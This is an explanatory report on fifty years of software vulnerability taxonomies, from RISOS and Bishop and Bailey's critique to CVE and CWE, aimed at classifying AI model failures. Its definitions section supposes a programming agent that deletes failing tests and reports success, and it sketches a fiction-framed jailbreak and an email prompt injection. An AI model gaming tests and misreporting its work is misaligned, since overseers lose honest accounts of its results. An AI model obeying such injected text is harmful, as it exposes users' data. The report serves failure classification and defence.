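# Lessons from software vulnerability taxonomies for classifying AI model failures

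## What is a vulnerability taxonomy, and what makes one good?

A vulnerability taxonomy is a set of classes for software security flaws, with rules for deciding which class a flaw belongs to. Researchers have built taxonomies since the 1970s, when two projects, Protection Analysis and RISOS, studied security errors in operating systems. They followed the example of biology and chemistry. If flaws come in kinds, as animals and elements do, then someone who knows the kinds can look for new flaws before attackers find them and avoid the mistakes that cause them. Since 1999, a public list has also assigned numbers to individual flaws. AI developers now need to classify failures too, such as users getting chatbots to bypass their safeguards and software agents cheating on their assigned tasks, and they can learn from five decades of experience with software flaws.

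### One flaw, several things to name

Suppose an online shop has a page where customers look up their orders by surname. The page's code pastes whatever the customer types into a database command written in the language SQL. A quotation mark in SQL ends a piece of text, so a visitor who types one followed by more SQL can add commands that the database will run. One visitor does this and downloads every customer's address.

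A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a specific product that lets someone break its security policy, the rules on who may do what. In this example, it is the flaw in the shop's order page. A *weakness* is a general type of mistake that can produce vulnerabilities in many products. Here, the weakness is putting outside text into a command without neutralising the characters that have a special meaning in that command. The *attack* is the string the visitor typed, and the *consequence* is the loss of the addresses. The *root cause* is the mistake without which the vulnerability would not exist, in this case the programmer's decision to build the command by pasting text together.

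People don't always separate these in everyday speech. "SQL injection", for example, can mean the weakness or the attack. They also don't match up one to one. The same weakness could have let the visitor delete orders, and the same addresses could have leaked through a stolen password. People can even disagree about where the flaw is. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the main list of weakness types, splits SQL injection into four points: where the code reads the input, where it checks the input wrongly, where it sends the finished query to the database, and where the database processes it. A programmer would probably pick the faulty check as the flaw, while a database administrator might pick the last step.

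Krsul's doctoral thesis, *Software Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), found three families of definition of "vulnerability" in use. One relied on a table of which users may access which files, another on the states that a computer can pass through, and the "fuzzy" family on what users, administrators and designers expect. All three depend on a policy, which is often unwritten. Krsul gives the example of a web browser whose user expects it to leave other files on the machine alone, while the operating system allows it to change any file the user can change. If the browser changes those files, it violates the user's policy but not the operating system's. The definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public list of flaws, still covers violations of "an explicit or implicit security policy".

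This report uses *model failure* as an umbrella term for jailbreaks, prompt injections and misaligned behaviour. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse or built safeguards to prevent. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may explain it when the user presents the request as a scene in a thriller. A *prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. An assistant summarising someone's email might read a line telling it to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, and forward them. *Misaligned behaviour* is behaviour that a model's developers or users did not intend, such as deception, and it can occur without an attacker. For instance, a programming agent that cannot get its code to pass the tests might delete the tests and report success.

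"Failure" is a fairly exact term for what people classify in AI models. Krsul, following the usage of software engineers, distinguishes an error (the developer's mistake), a fault (the difference between the incorrect program and a correct version), and a failure (the wrong result when the program runs). In ordinary software, a programmer can find the faulty line and write the correct one next to it. A neural network usually has no correct version for comparison, so people who classify model failures work mostly from what the model did.

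### Taxonomies, lists and scores

A taxonomy needs classes and rules for assigning items to them. Krsul complains that security writers call mere groupings taxonomies. In Krsul's view, one long catalogue of attacks is not a taxonomy because it has no procedure for placing an attack in it.

An *enumeration* only gives each item an identifier, and the items may overlap. A *severity scale* ranks flaws by how bad they are but doesn't describe what went wrong, so two flaws with the same high score may have nothing else in common.

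Four names recur in this field:

- Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public list that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier, which an authorised organisation called a CVE Numbering Authority, or CNA, assigns.
- Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the public list of weakness types that analysts use to label CVE records; SQL injection is number 89, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* notes, whichever product it turns up in.
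- The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs, adds weakness labels and severity scores to CVE records, though since April 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026), it does so automatically only for records that meet set criteria.
- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10.

David Mann and Steven Christey deliberately designed CVE as a list rather than a taxonomy. They worked on MITRE's internal security with tools from several vendors, which had no common names for flaws. One database called a 1991 flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, "nfs-guess", while another called it "NFS file handle guessing check", and a public advisory covered it together with other flaws under a title about patches. Staff had to read the descriptions and match them by hand. *Towards a Common Enumeration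 of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) proposed a list whose entries would hold only a unique name and a description.

Mann and Christey defended the idea by arguing that computer security stood roughly where chemistry had stood before Mendeleev. Chemists had needed a plain list of the elements before they could show how the elements relate. Lavoisier and three colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, and Mendeleev's periodic table appeared in 1869. Eugene Spafford, Krsul's thesis supervisor, agreed in a May 1999 message, *The nomenclature process in other fields* (spaf, 1999). He wrote that nobody had yet identified an underlying structure that would support an unambiguous taxonomy, so without further research "an enumeration is about the best we can hope for."

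### The usual tests

The tests that security authors apply to a taxonomy come largely from a 1994 book by Edward Amoroso. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, adopted six of them when they set out to classify attacks reported to the CERT Coordination Center, an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University:

1. Mutually exclusive: an item that fits one class fits no other.
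2. Exhaustive: the classes together cover every possibility.
3. Unambiguous: the classes are clear and precise enough to leave the classifier in no doubt.
4. Repeatable: repeated attempts give the same result, whoever makes them.
5. Accepted: the classes are logical and intuitive enough to win general approval.
6. Useful: the scheme gives insight into the field.

Most of the schemes that Howard and Longstaff reviewed failed at least one test, though in different ways. Plain lists of attack terms did worst. They usually include both "virus" and "logic bomb" (code that lies dormant until some condition sets it off), but these terms overlap because a virus may contain a logic bomb. A scheme with just three classes, for corrupted information, leaked information and denied service, puts many attacks clearly in one class but teaches the reader very little. A longer list derived from real cases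 could, with care, pass the first four tests and still lack any logic that people would remember or accept.

So the tests conflict, and Howard and Longstaff did not expect any scheme to pass them all. They wrote that a taxonomy is "an approximation of reality" and will fall short on some points, particularly where the data are imprecise, as security data tend to be. That is sensible, but it leaves open which of the six tests a scheme can fail and still be useful. The answer depends on what people want the scheme for.

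Krsul applied the tests to the features used to sort flaws. Each feature should be objective, meaning that the classifier observes it in the flaw rather than relying on opinion. It should also be deterministic, with a clear procedure for extracting it; repeatable, so that several people working separately agree on its value; and specific, so that the value is unique. Even well-defined classes are no help if nobody can observe the feature that separates them. Krsul pointed out that an earlier scheme of Howard's sorted attacks first by type of attacker, although only 0.8 per cent of the recorded attacks included that information.

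Krsul also borrowed a rule from medieval logic that each step in a classification should have a single ground of division. The question "Is this flaw a race condition or a configuration problem?" breaks the rule because a flaw can be both. A race condition is a flaw whose effect depends on which of two operations happens first. The thesis compares this kind of question to identifying members of the dog family by asking whether an animal has legs or hair. One remedy is to split the question into *facets*, independent questions that the classifier answers for every item, such as where the flaw lies and when somebody introduced it.

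Krsul defines the sixth test, usefulness, more precisely than Howard and Longstaff do. For Krsul, a good taxonomy has explanatory value, because it supports general statements about the members of a class, and predictive value, because its gaps suggest things that nobody has seen yet. The periodic table had both kinds of value, but Krsul thought that many taxonomies in computing had neither. Programmers can apply a more modest standard, which is whether the label helps anyone fix the flaw or avoid the next one.

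### Bishop and Bailey's stricter definition

In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, Bishop and Bailey (1996) took biological classification as their standard, because it always puts two animals of the same kind in the same kingdom, phylum, class, order, family and genus. They defined a vulnerable state of a computer system as one that the security policy authorises, but from which authorised steps can lead to an unauthorised state. In the shop example, the system permits every step: the visitor may type in the box, the page may query the database, and the database may answer.

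A taxonomy, on their definition, is a sequence of decision procedures that assigns each vulnerable state exactly one tuple. A tuple is an ordered list of values, here with one value from each procedure. If the procedures are d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, then a vulnerable state v receives

(d₁(v), d₂(v), …, dₙ(v)),

and the scheme fails if any procedure can return two different values for the same v. Many flaws may share a tuple, and they need to, since Bishop and Bailey wanted to count how many members of a class were known and to direct effort at the crowded classes. What the definition rules out is one flaw with two tuples. By that standard the leading schemes of the time failed, as Bishop and Bailey showed with two real flaws that each fitted in several places.

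The definition allows a taxonomy to use several facets, provided each flaw has only one value for each facet. A tuple has several positions, so a flaw can be classified as an input error, introduced during coding, in a web server, without violating uniqueness.

Krsul objected that the authorised states of a system like Unix or Windows NT are very hard to specify, because every program has its own intended behaviour and what is authorised also depends on the user and the environment. Uniqueness, meaning that each flaw gets exactly one value, also guarantees very little by itself. A scheme that sorted flaws by the first letter of the product's name would meet that requirement, and any two clerks would agree on the labels, but it would be worthless to a programmer. Agreement between classifiers, which researchers measure by having several people label the same items separately, is therefore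 necessary for a good scheme but not sufficient.

### What the scheme is for

Bishop and Bailey hoped that one taxonomy could help designers anticipate flaws, help testers detect them, help programmers eliminate them and help monitoring software notice attacks. Experience with real tools makes this look optimistic. Here is how the shop's flaw would need sorting for five common jobs:

| Job | Where the shop's flaw belongs |
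|---|---|
| Finding flaws | With others that the same test reveals |
| Preventing flaws | With others that the same change in coding practice would remove |
| Counting flaws | In one class only, at a fixed level of detail |
| Ranking flaws | With others that do comparable damage |
| Sharing reports | In no class at all, as long as everyone uses the same name for it |

Mann and Christey encountered these differences in their own office, where several databases had entries called "vulnerabilities" but the entries were different kinds of things. A scanner, which probes a network for known flaws, has an entry for each probe. An intrusion detector has an entry for each attack pattern it can recognise in traffic. An academic taxonomy groups flaws by type of fault, and the people who manage a company's risk care about which of their machines a flaw exposes.

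The first problem is counting, because people must agree on what one vulnerability is before they can count them consistently. When Mann and Christey tried to find out how many NFS flaws existed, one scanner had 13 probes for them, all citing the same six advisories, while searches of two databases returned 20 results and four. None of these numbers was wrong for its own purpose. Mann and Christey chose to count at a level more specific than "buffer overflow" (any program that writes past the end of its allotted memory) but more general than each individual fault in each program.

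The same flaw can need to be recorded as two weaknesses for prevention but as one vulnerability for counting. Sometimes a program calculates how much memory it needs, but the result is too large for the space that holds it and wraps round to a small number. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. MITRE's glossary treats this as a chain of two weaknesses, an integer overflow that leads to a buffer overflow, and calls the first the root cause. A programmer trying to prevent the flaw wants to know about both. Under the CVE Program's rules, CNAs treat the pair as one vulnerability when the second overflow happens only because of the first, which is right for a list that should not number the same problem twice.

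Sharing reports is easier with fewer fields, because each extra field gives organisations something else to disagree about. Mann and Christey tried to record which operating systems each flaw affected, but listing every version with every combination of patches was unworkable. The alternative was four coarse groups (Unix, Microsoft, Macintosh and other), and they gave up on precise records for the time being. Even a common name alone saves a lot of work. Translating directly between every pair of n databases takes n(n − 1)/2 mappings, which is 45 for ten databases, while mapping each database to one shared list takes only ten. This loses some precision, because two databases may match each other more closely than either matches the list.

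How a flaw ranks depends on facts outside the code. The shop's flaw is urgent on a public site full of customer records and nearly harmless on a disconnected test machine, even though the faulty line and its fix are the same. Classifying flaws by damage would therefore separate two cases that classifying by mistake would group together.

MITRE stopped looking for a single way to arrange its list of weaknesses and organised the same entries in one view for software developers and another for academic researchers. The same approach suits model failures. Someone testing a chatbot would file the nerve-agent thriller under fictional framing, with other prompts that use the same trick. Someone assessing the danger would group it with other prompts that yield chemical weapons advice, including plain requests that the model failed to refuse.

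## Why did the early taxonomies put one flaw in several classes?

The early taxonomies gave one flaw several labels because they did not specify which part of the system to classify it by or how much detail to consider. When someone sends a program too much text, one person can blame the program for not checking the length, and another can blame the operating system for letting the text overwrite something important. Bishop and Bailey demonstrated the problem in 1996 by classifying two real Unix flaws under three schemes. Researchers tried several fixes, but each left some of the ambiguity.

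### RISOS and Protection Analysis

The Research in Secured Operating Systems project, or RISOS, ran at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California with money from ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Its staff studied three commercial operating systems and wrote mainly for the people who managed government computer centres. Abbott, Chin and colleagues (1976), in *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems*, sorted operating-system flaws into seven classes:

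1. Incomplete parameter validation: the system does not fully check a value that a user's program hands it, such as a memory address outside the user's own space.
2. Inconsistent parameter validation: two routines check the same thing by different rules. For example, the routine that grants access to a file accepts a name with a blank in it, but the routines that revoke access reject such names, so the access becomes permanent.
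3. Implicit sharing of privileged or confidential data: the system leaves other people's passwords in working memory that the user can read.
4. Asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization: the system checks a value, and the user changes it before the system uses it.
5. Inadequate identification, authorization or authentication: the system runs a user's counterfeit program because it has the same name as one of the system's own.
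6. Violable prohibition or limit: the manual states a limit that the system does not enforce.
7. Exploitable logic error: other bugs that a user can exploit, such as a login program that fails to count a wrong password if the user presses the interrupt key at the right moment.

Some of these classes name a check that the system failed to make, and others name something the user managed to do, so one flaw can easily fit a class of each kind. *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, a later paper by Bishop, gives the example of a program that passes the core of the operating system an address in protected memory, and the system then changes the memory at that address. This flaw is both incomplete validation and a violable limit. The original examples overlap too. Two of them let an attacker keep guessing passwords, but Abbott and colleagues put the system with no effective limit on guesses under inadequate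 identification and the login program with the interrupt key under logic errors.

The seven classes were one part of a larger scheme, though later reviewers tend to discuss only these. Abbott and colleagues wrote a sentence with five blanks, for the type of user, the type of flaw, the resource at stake, the method and the result. In their example, an ordinary user exploits an operating-system flaw to reach information, by scavenging through what others have left behind, and reads the data. RISOS therefore already separated the flaw from the attacker and the consequence. The overlaps arose among the seven classes, which were subdivisions of "operating system", one of six possible entries in the blank for the flaw.

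The Protection Analysis project at the University of Southern California covered more systems, and its aims included finding flaws automatically where possible (Bisbey and Hollingworth, *Protection Analysis*, 1978). Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (1994), report that its staff recorded more than 100 errors from six operating systems, sorted them into ten categories and later regrouped these into four. Domain errors let information cross a boundary between protected areas, as when a new file still contains someone else's deleted data. Validation errors are missing or faulty checks. Naming errors include two names for one object. Serialization errors occur when one operation interrupts another that should have run without a break.

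These categories were broad and easy to rearrange. Carlstedt acknowledged in *Protection Errors in Operating Systems*, one of the project's reports, that the class of validation errors was "a very broad one". In 1978 Peter Neumann presented the results as nine classes under four headings that differed from the project's four categories, and he made naming errors a subdivision of "improper protection". Bishop and Bailey tested Neumann's version. The project never published its database of errors, which no longer exists, so nobody can check which arrangement fitted the errors better.

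### Landwehr's questions and Aslam's tests

Landwehr and colleagues, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, collected 50 documented flaws and classified each by how it entered the system, when it entered, and where in the system it appears. To classify how flaws entered, they first separated intentional flaws from accidental ones, then divided the accidental flaws into six kinds, taken mostly from RISOS and Protection Analysis. The times of entry range from the first design to daily operation, and the locations include hardware and the various parts of the software.

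Landwehr and colleagues hoped that counting the flaws in each class would show where to spend money. If most flaws are accidents, more testing and code review should help, but if programmers plant most of the serious ones, a company would do better to hire more trustworthy programmers. In their sample, 22 flaws came from requirements or design and 15 from source code. They warned against reading much into these numbers because they had picked the cases for variety.

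Nine of the 50 listed flaws entered while a system was in operation, and all nine were malicious programs such as viruses. According to *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, Howard objected that a virus is not a flaw, since the flaw is the defect that let the virus in. This criticism is fair, and it shows how easily a list of flaws can include things that are not flaws.

In *Use of A Taxonomy of Security Faults* (1996), Aslam, Krsul and Spafford complained that earlier schemes could put a flaw in more than one category because nobody had clearly stated the criteria for choosing. Their own scheme divided coding faults into synchronization errors (bad timing) and condition validation errors (missing or wrong checks). It also covered two kinds of fault outside the code: configuration errors, which people make when they install software, and environment faults, which come from the surroundings in which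 the software runs.

An environment fault can occur even when every part works as specified. In early versions of SunOS, a Unix system, a user could make a link called "-i" to a script that ran with higher privileges. One part of the system passed this name to another, which treated "-i" as a request for an interactive session and gave the user a command prompt with those privileges.

Aslam and colleagues supplied yes-or-no questions for each class. For a race condition, the question is whether an attacker exploits the error in a gap between two operations. The questions for a boundary condition error include whether a process tried to read or write beyond a valid address. Those for an environment fault include whether the error occurs only on a specific machine in a particular configuration. Aslam and colleagues expected such questions to "distinctly classify each fault".

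### The xterm and fingerd flaws

Bishop and Bailey tested RISOS, Protection Analysis and Aslam's scheme. Their first example was a flaw in xterm, a program that displays a text terminal in a window. On Unix, xterm ran with the powers of root, the account that may do anything. A user could have xterm log the session to a file. Since root can write to any file, xterm first checked whether the user could write to the chosen file, and then opened the file by name. Between these two steps, an attacker could replace the file with a link of the same name to the system's password file. xterm would then add the log to the password file, which let the attacker create a root account without a password.

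The other flaw was in fingerd, a program that answered requests from other computers for information about a user. It set aside 512 bytes of memory for the name in the request but didn't check that the name fit. Just beyond that space was the return address, which determines where the processor continues after reading the name. An attacker could send 536 bytes. The first 512 held a small program, and the last 24 overwrote the return address and some neighbouring data. The processor then ran the attacker's program. The Internet worm of 1988 made this flaw famous.

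Each flaw involves the flawed program, the attacker's program and the operating system both programs use. The table shows each flaw's class from each of these viewpoints, at the level of the code.

| Flaw | Scheme | Flawed program | Attacker's program | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xterm | RISOS | Asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization | Exploitable logic error, and violable limit | Inconsistent parameter validation |
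| xterm | Protection Analysis | Improper change | Improper deallocation or deletion | Improper indivisibility |
| xterm | Aslam | Access rights validation error | Object installed with incorrect permissions | Inadequate serialization |
| fingerd | RISOS | Incomplete parameter validation | Violable limit | Inadequate identification, authentication or authorization |
| fingerd | Protection Analysis | Improper validation | Improper choice of operand or operation | Improper isolation of implementation detail |
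| fingerd | Aslam | Boundary condition error | Boundary condition error | Environment fault |

Only one of the six rows gives the same class from two viewpoints, but the individual labels are reasonable. In the Protection Analysis row for xterm, the program's viewpoint is that the file behind the name changed between the check and the opening. From the attacker's viewpoint, the attacking program deleted a connection between a name and a file that should have stayed in place. From the operating system's viewpoint, checking and opening should have been one indivisible step. Aslam and colleagues classed the xterm flaw as a synchronization error, which agrees with only the operating system's column.

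### Viewpoint and level of abstraction

Bishop and Bailey's first explanation was that none of the schemes specified a viewpoint for classifying a flaw. The attacker's column is the weakest part of their case, because an overlong name is an attack, not a vulnerability, and a scheme could exclude attacks. Even without that column, the flaw's class differs between the flawed program's and the operating system's columns in all six rows.

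A flaw's class also depends on the level of abstraction, meaning how much detail the classifier ignores. Bishop describes a flaw like the one in xterm at three levels under RISOS. At the lowest level, it is inconsistent validation, because two successive requests to the operating system fail to check that a name still refers to the same file. At a higher level, it is a race condition, which falls under inadequate serialization. At the highest level, it is an exploitable logic error, because somebody can delete an object while a program is using it.

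The fingerd flaw also changes class under Protection Analysis. In the table, the label at the level of the operating system is improper isolation, because a user can write to a return address that should be out of reach. If the classifier treats the return address as just another object, the flaw becomes an improper change to that object. At the level of the whole design, the system should never run data as instructions, so the flaw is an improper choice of initial protection. This last label is wrong at the level of the code, because Unix kept the return address and the input in the same area of memory, and a program had to be able to write there.

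A rule such as "always classify at the third level" wouldn't work, because operating systems have different numbers of levels. Bishop mentions one design with six and another with fifteen. Bishop also considered recording all three viewpoints for each flaw, which is more promising, but the classes overlap so much that someone classifying a flaw may not know which class to enter even for a single viewpoint. For example, Bishop's own paper classifies the fingerd flaw from the operating system's viewpoint as a violable limit in one passage and as inadequate authorization in another.

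Aslam's questions did not produce unique classes because each series only tests whether a flaw belongs to one class, and a "yes" there doesn't rule out a "yes" elsewhere. The fingerd attack writes beyond a valid address, so the flaw is a boundary condition error. The attack also depends on how a particular kind of machine arranges its memory, so the flaw is also an environment fault. The questions did help a little, since Bishop notes that without them the flaw could also have gone under access rights validation. If Aslam had fixed the order of the questions and stopped at the first "yes", everyone would have given the flaw the same single label, but that label would have depended on the order chosen.

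Bishop and Bailey tested only two flaws and assigned all of the labels themselves. They proved that the schemes allow several defensible labels for the same flaw, which is enough to fail their definition of a taxonomy. They did not measure how often separate classifiers would disagree in practice.

### Separate questions

Landwehr's work already offered one fix by treating "how", "when" and "where" as facets. Bishop (1995), in *A Taxonomy of UNIX System and Network Vulnerabilities*, also classified Unix flaws along several axes. Landwehr and colleagues recorded the fingerd flaw as an accidental validation error that entered in the source code and sits in a privileged utility. This record looks much tidier than the table above.

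But facets only remove conflicts between questions, so a flaw can still fit several classes within one question. Landwehr and colleagues said they made the classes exclusive "where feasible", but that it often wasn't feasible at the finer levels. For instance, they list the fingerd flaw under utilities but also cite it as an example in their discussion of device management.

Landwehr and colleagues had more trouble classifying a flaw involving chfn, a Unix command for changing the full name on a user's account. If someone entered too long a name, chfn left a blank line in the password file, which another routine turned into an account with no name, no password and root privileges. They placed the flaw in the part of the operating system that handles identification, but conceded that it might lie in chfn, in the routine that rewrote the blank line, or "at the highest level" in the absence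 of a rule against nameless accounts. The difficulty came from differences in viewpoint and level of abstraction, two problems that Bishop and Bailey described two years later.

The "how" question is also hard to answer because the answer can depend on what a programmer was thinking. Many copies of the mail program sendmail shipped with a debugging option switched on, which let strangers run commands. Landwehr and colleagues classified this flaw as intentional but not malicious, but added that the same code would be a malicious trapdoor if somebody had left the option in deliberately.

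### One property at a time

Bishop's later paper dropped the requirement that each flaw belong to a single class. In the new scheme, each class has exactly one property, and the classifier answers "yes" or "no" to whether a flaw has it. The scheme splits the question "Does the flaw come from the code or from the environment?" into two, and the answer to both can be "yes". Bishop also excluded motives, which are hard to establish and don't help anyone find new flaws. Even "coding fault" was too vague, since one can always argue that the programmer should have checked the environment.

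The properties are conditions that must hold for the vulnerability to exist, which Bishop calls characteristics. The fingerd flaw has four:

| Condition | If the condition does not hold |
|---|---|
| The program does not check the length of the input | The input cannot reach the return address |
| The user can alter the return address | The program continues at the right place, even after an overflow |
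| The program does not check that the input is a user name or network address | On most Unix systems the program crashes instead of running the attacker's code |
| The system does not check whether it is running data or instructions | The jump into the input causes a fault |

Blocking any one of the four conditions stops the attack. The xterm flaw needs two conditions: a gap between checking a file name and opening the file, and an attacker who can change what the name refers to. Removing either one stops the attack.

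In Bishop's notation, C(v) is the set of characteristics of a vulnerability v. If C(v₁) and C(v₂) share a characteristic, removing it blocks both vulnerabilities. Bishop calls the number of shared characteristics, |C(v₁) ∩ C(v₂)|, the distance between the two vulnerabilities, although a larger number means they are more alike. A short list of characteristics could in principle cover many vulnerabilities. Ten characteristics have 1,023 non-empty combinations, but many of these would not be vulnerabilities.

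This approach handles levels of abstraction fairly well. Bishop's example is a program that launches another without resetting PATH, the list of directories Unix searches for programs. That is a case of failing to reset the new program's environment, which is a case of giving the new program the wrong protection. Each description is a special case of the next, so a classifier can accept all three.

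It deals less well with viewpoint. For example, an attacker can impersonate a trusted computer over a network if the attacker can predict a number that the victim will send, and if the victim never hears from the real trusted computer, which would otherwise break off the connection. In the best-known case, the attacker silenced the trusted computer by flooding it with messages. From that computer's viewpoint, the flaw is that too many messages can block it. The attacker would see the flood as just one way to keep the computer silent. Bishop suggested keeping a separate set of characteristics for each viewpoint and admitted that the matter needed more study.

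The answers can also vary from machine to machine. On some computers ordinary text is a valid sequence of instructions, so checking that the input looks like a name would not help. Some vendors stopped their systems from running data in the area of memory that fingerd used but still allowed it in other areas. Bishop's central hypothesis was that every vulnerability has one smallest set of independent conditions, but the paper leaves this as an open question. In 2012, Engle, Bishop and two colleagues published a taxonomy of characteristics for buffer overflows alone, which was a much smaller task than covering every kind of flaw.

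### Written policies

Other attempts to fix the taxonomies used the security policy to define what counts as a vulnerability. Krsul took this approach and classified flaws by the assumptions programmers make about the environment their programs will run in. The xterm flaw fits this scheme well because its programmer assumed that a file name would still refer to the same file a moment later.

Engle objects that a definition based on policy moves the ambiguity into the policy. In *A Practical Formalism for Vulnerability Comparison* (2006), Engle, Whalen and colleagues reported that "ambiguous or conflicting notions" of security, policy and vulnerability had obstructed their own attempt to build a classification. They responded by defining these terms formally, and Engle continued this approach in a 2010 dissertation on analysing vulnerabilities through policy.

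A written policy can still be ambiguous. Bishop gives the example of a policy that "electronic mail will be confidential", which is unclear about whether the addresses of the sender and the recipient are covered. The designer of the mail program may leave hiding the addresses to the network software, while the designer of the network software expects the mail program to do it, so neither program hides them.

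Often a system has no written security policy. Landwehr and colleagues decided that a personal computer without a policy can still have a security flaw, because its owner reasonably expects that a new commercial program won't delete every file. They also thought that letting users install their own programs would be a flaw in an air traffic control system, but that forbidding it on a home computer would be ridiculous.

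The people who set up the CVE list ran into the same difficulty in its first year. In *Universal vs. Environmental Policy, and the "vulnerability" term* (1999), a message to the list's board, one member wrote that what someone calls a vulnerability is "an interpretation of the specific situation". The member distinguished violations of policies that apply everywhere from violations of those specific to one environment. The distinction is sensible, but people still have to agree on which policies apply everywhere.

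Security professionals still disagree about individual records. Empirical Security's *The Vulnerability Identity Crisis* describes an integer overflow in a command-line program. Exploiting it lets a person run commands, which they could already do. One professional may call this a vulnerability, while another may call it an ordinary bug because the attacker crosses no boundary.

Bishop thought most people would agree that a particular event breaks security but disagree about an abstract definition of "secure". If so, it is easier to collect agreed cases and work out their conditions than to agree on a policy first. Cases like the integer overflow would still be disputed, but they would not hold up the classification of everything else.

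### Did each flaw need one class?

If each flaw belongs to only one class, the class counts add up to the total number of flaws, which is convenient for the counting that Bishop and Bailey had in mind. But classes don't need to be exclusive to count the flaws that involve a missing length check. A researcher can ask whether each flaw involves one and count every "yes". Some of those flaws will also appear in other counts, just as some flaws fit more than one class in CWE.

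Assigning a flaw to a single class also loses useful information. A programmer who learns only that fingerd had a boundary condition error would add a length check, which is the right repair for fingerd. The maker of the operating system would benefit more from knowing that the attack also relied on running data as instructions, since preventing that could block attacks on many other programs. Landwehr and colleagues likewise found that security breaches, like accidents, typically have several causes.

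Bishop's yes-or-no scheme can satisfy the 1996 definition, which required exactly one value from each decision procedure. If every procedure returns "yes" or "no", a flaw can belong to several classes and still have only one list of values. The fingerd flaw, for example, gets "yes" for four conditions in the table above and "no" for the two that describe xterm. The problem with the early schemes was therefore that their questions had more than one correct answer. Allowing a flaw into several classes would not have been a defect in itself.

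When people need a single label, for instance to decide which team should receive a report, they can agree on a convention. Landwehr and colleagues used one for rwall, a program that sends a message to everyone logged in to a computer. It read the list of recipients from a file that any user could edit, so an attacker could add the password file to the list and have rwall overwrite it. The researchers filed the flaw under system initialization because setting the right permissions at that stage would eliminate it. But they noted that some Unix systems needed the file to stay editable by everyone. On those systems, filing the flaw where the repair belongs would mean filing it under rwall instead.

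## Why did the Common Weakness Enumeration last when its classes overlap?

CWE has probably lasted because tool makers, software buyers and the US government needed shared numbers for types of mistake and could tolerate overlap between them. Its maintainers have removed some overlaps and found ways to describe others, and in October 2026 they added a formal way to record that two entries overlap. The Bugs Framework, a tidier scheme from NIST, has not replaced CWE.

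### Two lists from 2005

By the mid-2000s, companies were selling static analysis tools, which scan a program's source code for mistakes without running it. Buyers had no good way to compare them, because two products could both claim to find "buffer overflows" and mean different things. *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration* (Martin, Christey and Jarzombek, 2005) reported that large organisations wanted to require such scans in their contracts but had no standard names for what the scans should find. MITRE's CVE team had sorted its records into groups, but according to MITRE's *History* these were too coarse for describing what a scanner does.

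Two more detailed lists appeared that year. Tsipenyuk, Chess and McGraw wrote *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms* for programmers who were not security experts. Two of the three worked for Fortify Software, which sold a code scanner, and their list included only mistakes that a scanner could find. They grouped specific coding errors into seven "kingdoms", such as input validation, time and state, and encapsulation, and added an eighth for problems outside the code. They kept the number small because people can keep track of only about seven things. They also chose terms that programmers would recognise over theoretical completeness.

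The kingdoms overlap a good deal. Buffer overflow belongs to input validation, but the misuse of text-handling functions, which causes buffer overflows, belongs to "API abuse" (breaking the rules for calling another piece of code). Christey, who had helped design CVE, later pointed out that one could describe almost any mistake as API abuse.

Christey (2006) started from real cases in *PLOVER*, the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers, which sorted more than 1,400 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers into 290 types in 28 groups. Christey distinguished *primary* mistakes, which exist on their own, from *resultant* ones, which exist only because of another problem. Many flaws, like the one in xterm, had several contributing factors. Christey noted that such flaws could fit two or more categories and called them "good stress testers for any classification scheme".

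MITRE combined PLOVER with Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, Landwehr's categories and several other lists, and released the first version of CWE in 2006. Martin and colleagues had planned three tiers, with hundreds of entries at the bottom, 25 to 50 groups in the middle and 5 to 10 at the top. But the early drafts contained duplicates and inconsistent classifications because many people had taken turns maintaining a single tree, as Christey (2008) explained in *The Evolution of the CWE Development and Research Views*. In one draft, "Web Problems" did not include cross-site scripting, a very common flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser.

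The names also misled people, some of whom chose labels without reading the descriptions. "Often Misused: Authentication", a name inherited from Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, covered only reliance on a single function that looks up a user's login name, though it sounds like a heading for every kind of login problem. MITRE's *Process* (2009) records that MITRE renamed this entry and many others before it published the first official version in September 2008, after nine drafts.

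### Four levels of detail

CWE now places each weakness at one of four levels. *Pillars* are the most abstract. *Classes* are more specific but usually don't depend on any language or technology. *Bases* have enough detail to suggest how to find or prevent the mistake, and *variants*, the most specific, usually concern a particular language or technology. MITRE describes the differences in terms of dimensions, such as what the program does, what it acts on, and which language it is written in. A class typically specifies one or two dimensions, a base two or three, and a variant three to five.

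Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2014, shows how the levels work. It was in OpenSSL, software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. To check that a connection was still working, one computer could send another a short message and ask for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, but OpenSSL did not check this against the actual length. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent thousands, and get back those bytes plus whatever came next in the other computer's memory, which could include private encryption keys.

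| Level | Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | CWE-664 | Mishandling a resource at any point between creating and releasing it |
| Class | CWE-118 | Going outside the valid range of anything with numbered positions |
| Class | CWE-119 | Reading or writing outside a memory buffer, a block of memory set aside for some data |
| Base | CWE-125 | Reading outside a buffer |
| Variant | CWE-126 | Reading past the end of a buffer |

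All five entries correctly describe Heartbleed, and each is a special case of the one above it. This nesting resolves much of Bishop and Bailey's complaint about levels of abstraction. If one analyst labels the flaw CWE-119 and another labels it CWE-126, anyone can see from the tree that the labels are compatible.

The levels can also help people look for missing entries. In 2008, CWE-119 was the only entry directly below CWE-118 in the research version of the tree. Christey suggested checking whether programs make the same mistake with other things that have numbered positions, such as parts of a file located by counting from the start. This is a small example of the predictive value that Krsul wanted from a taxonomy.

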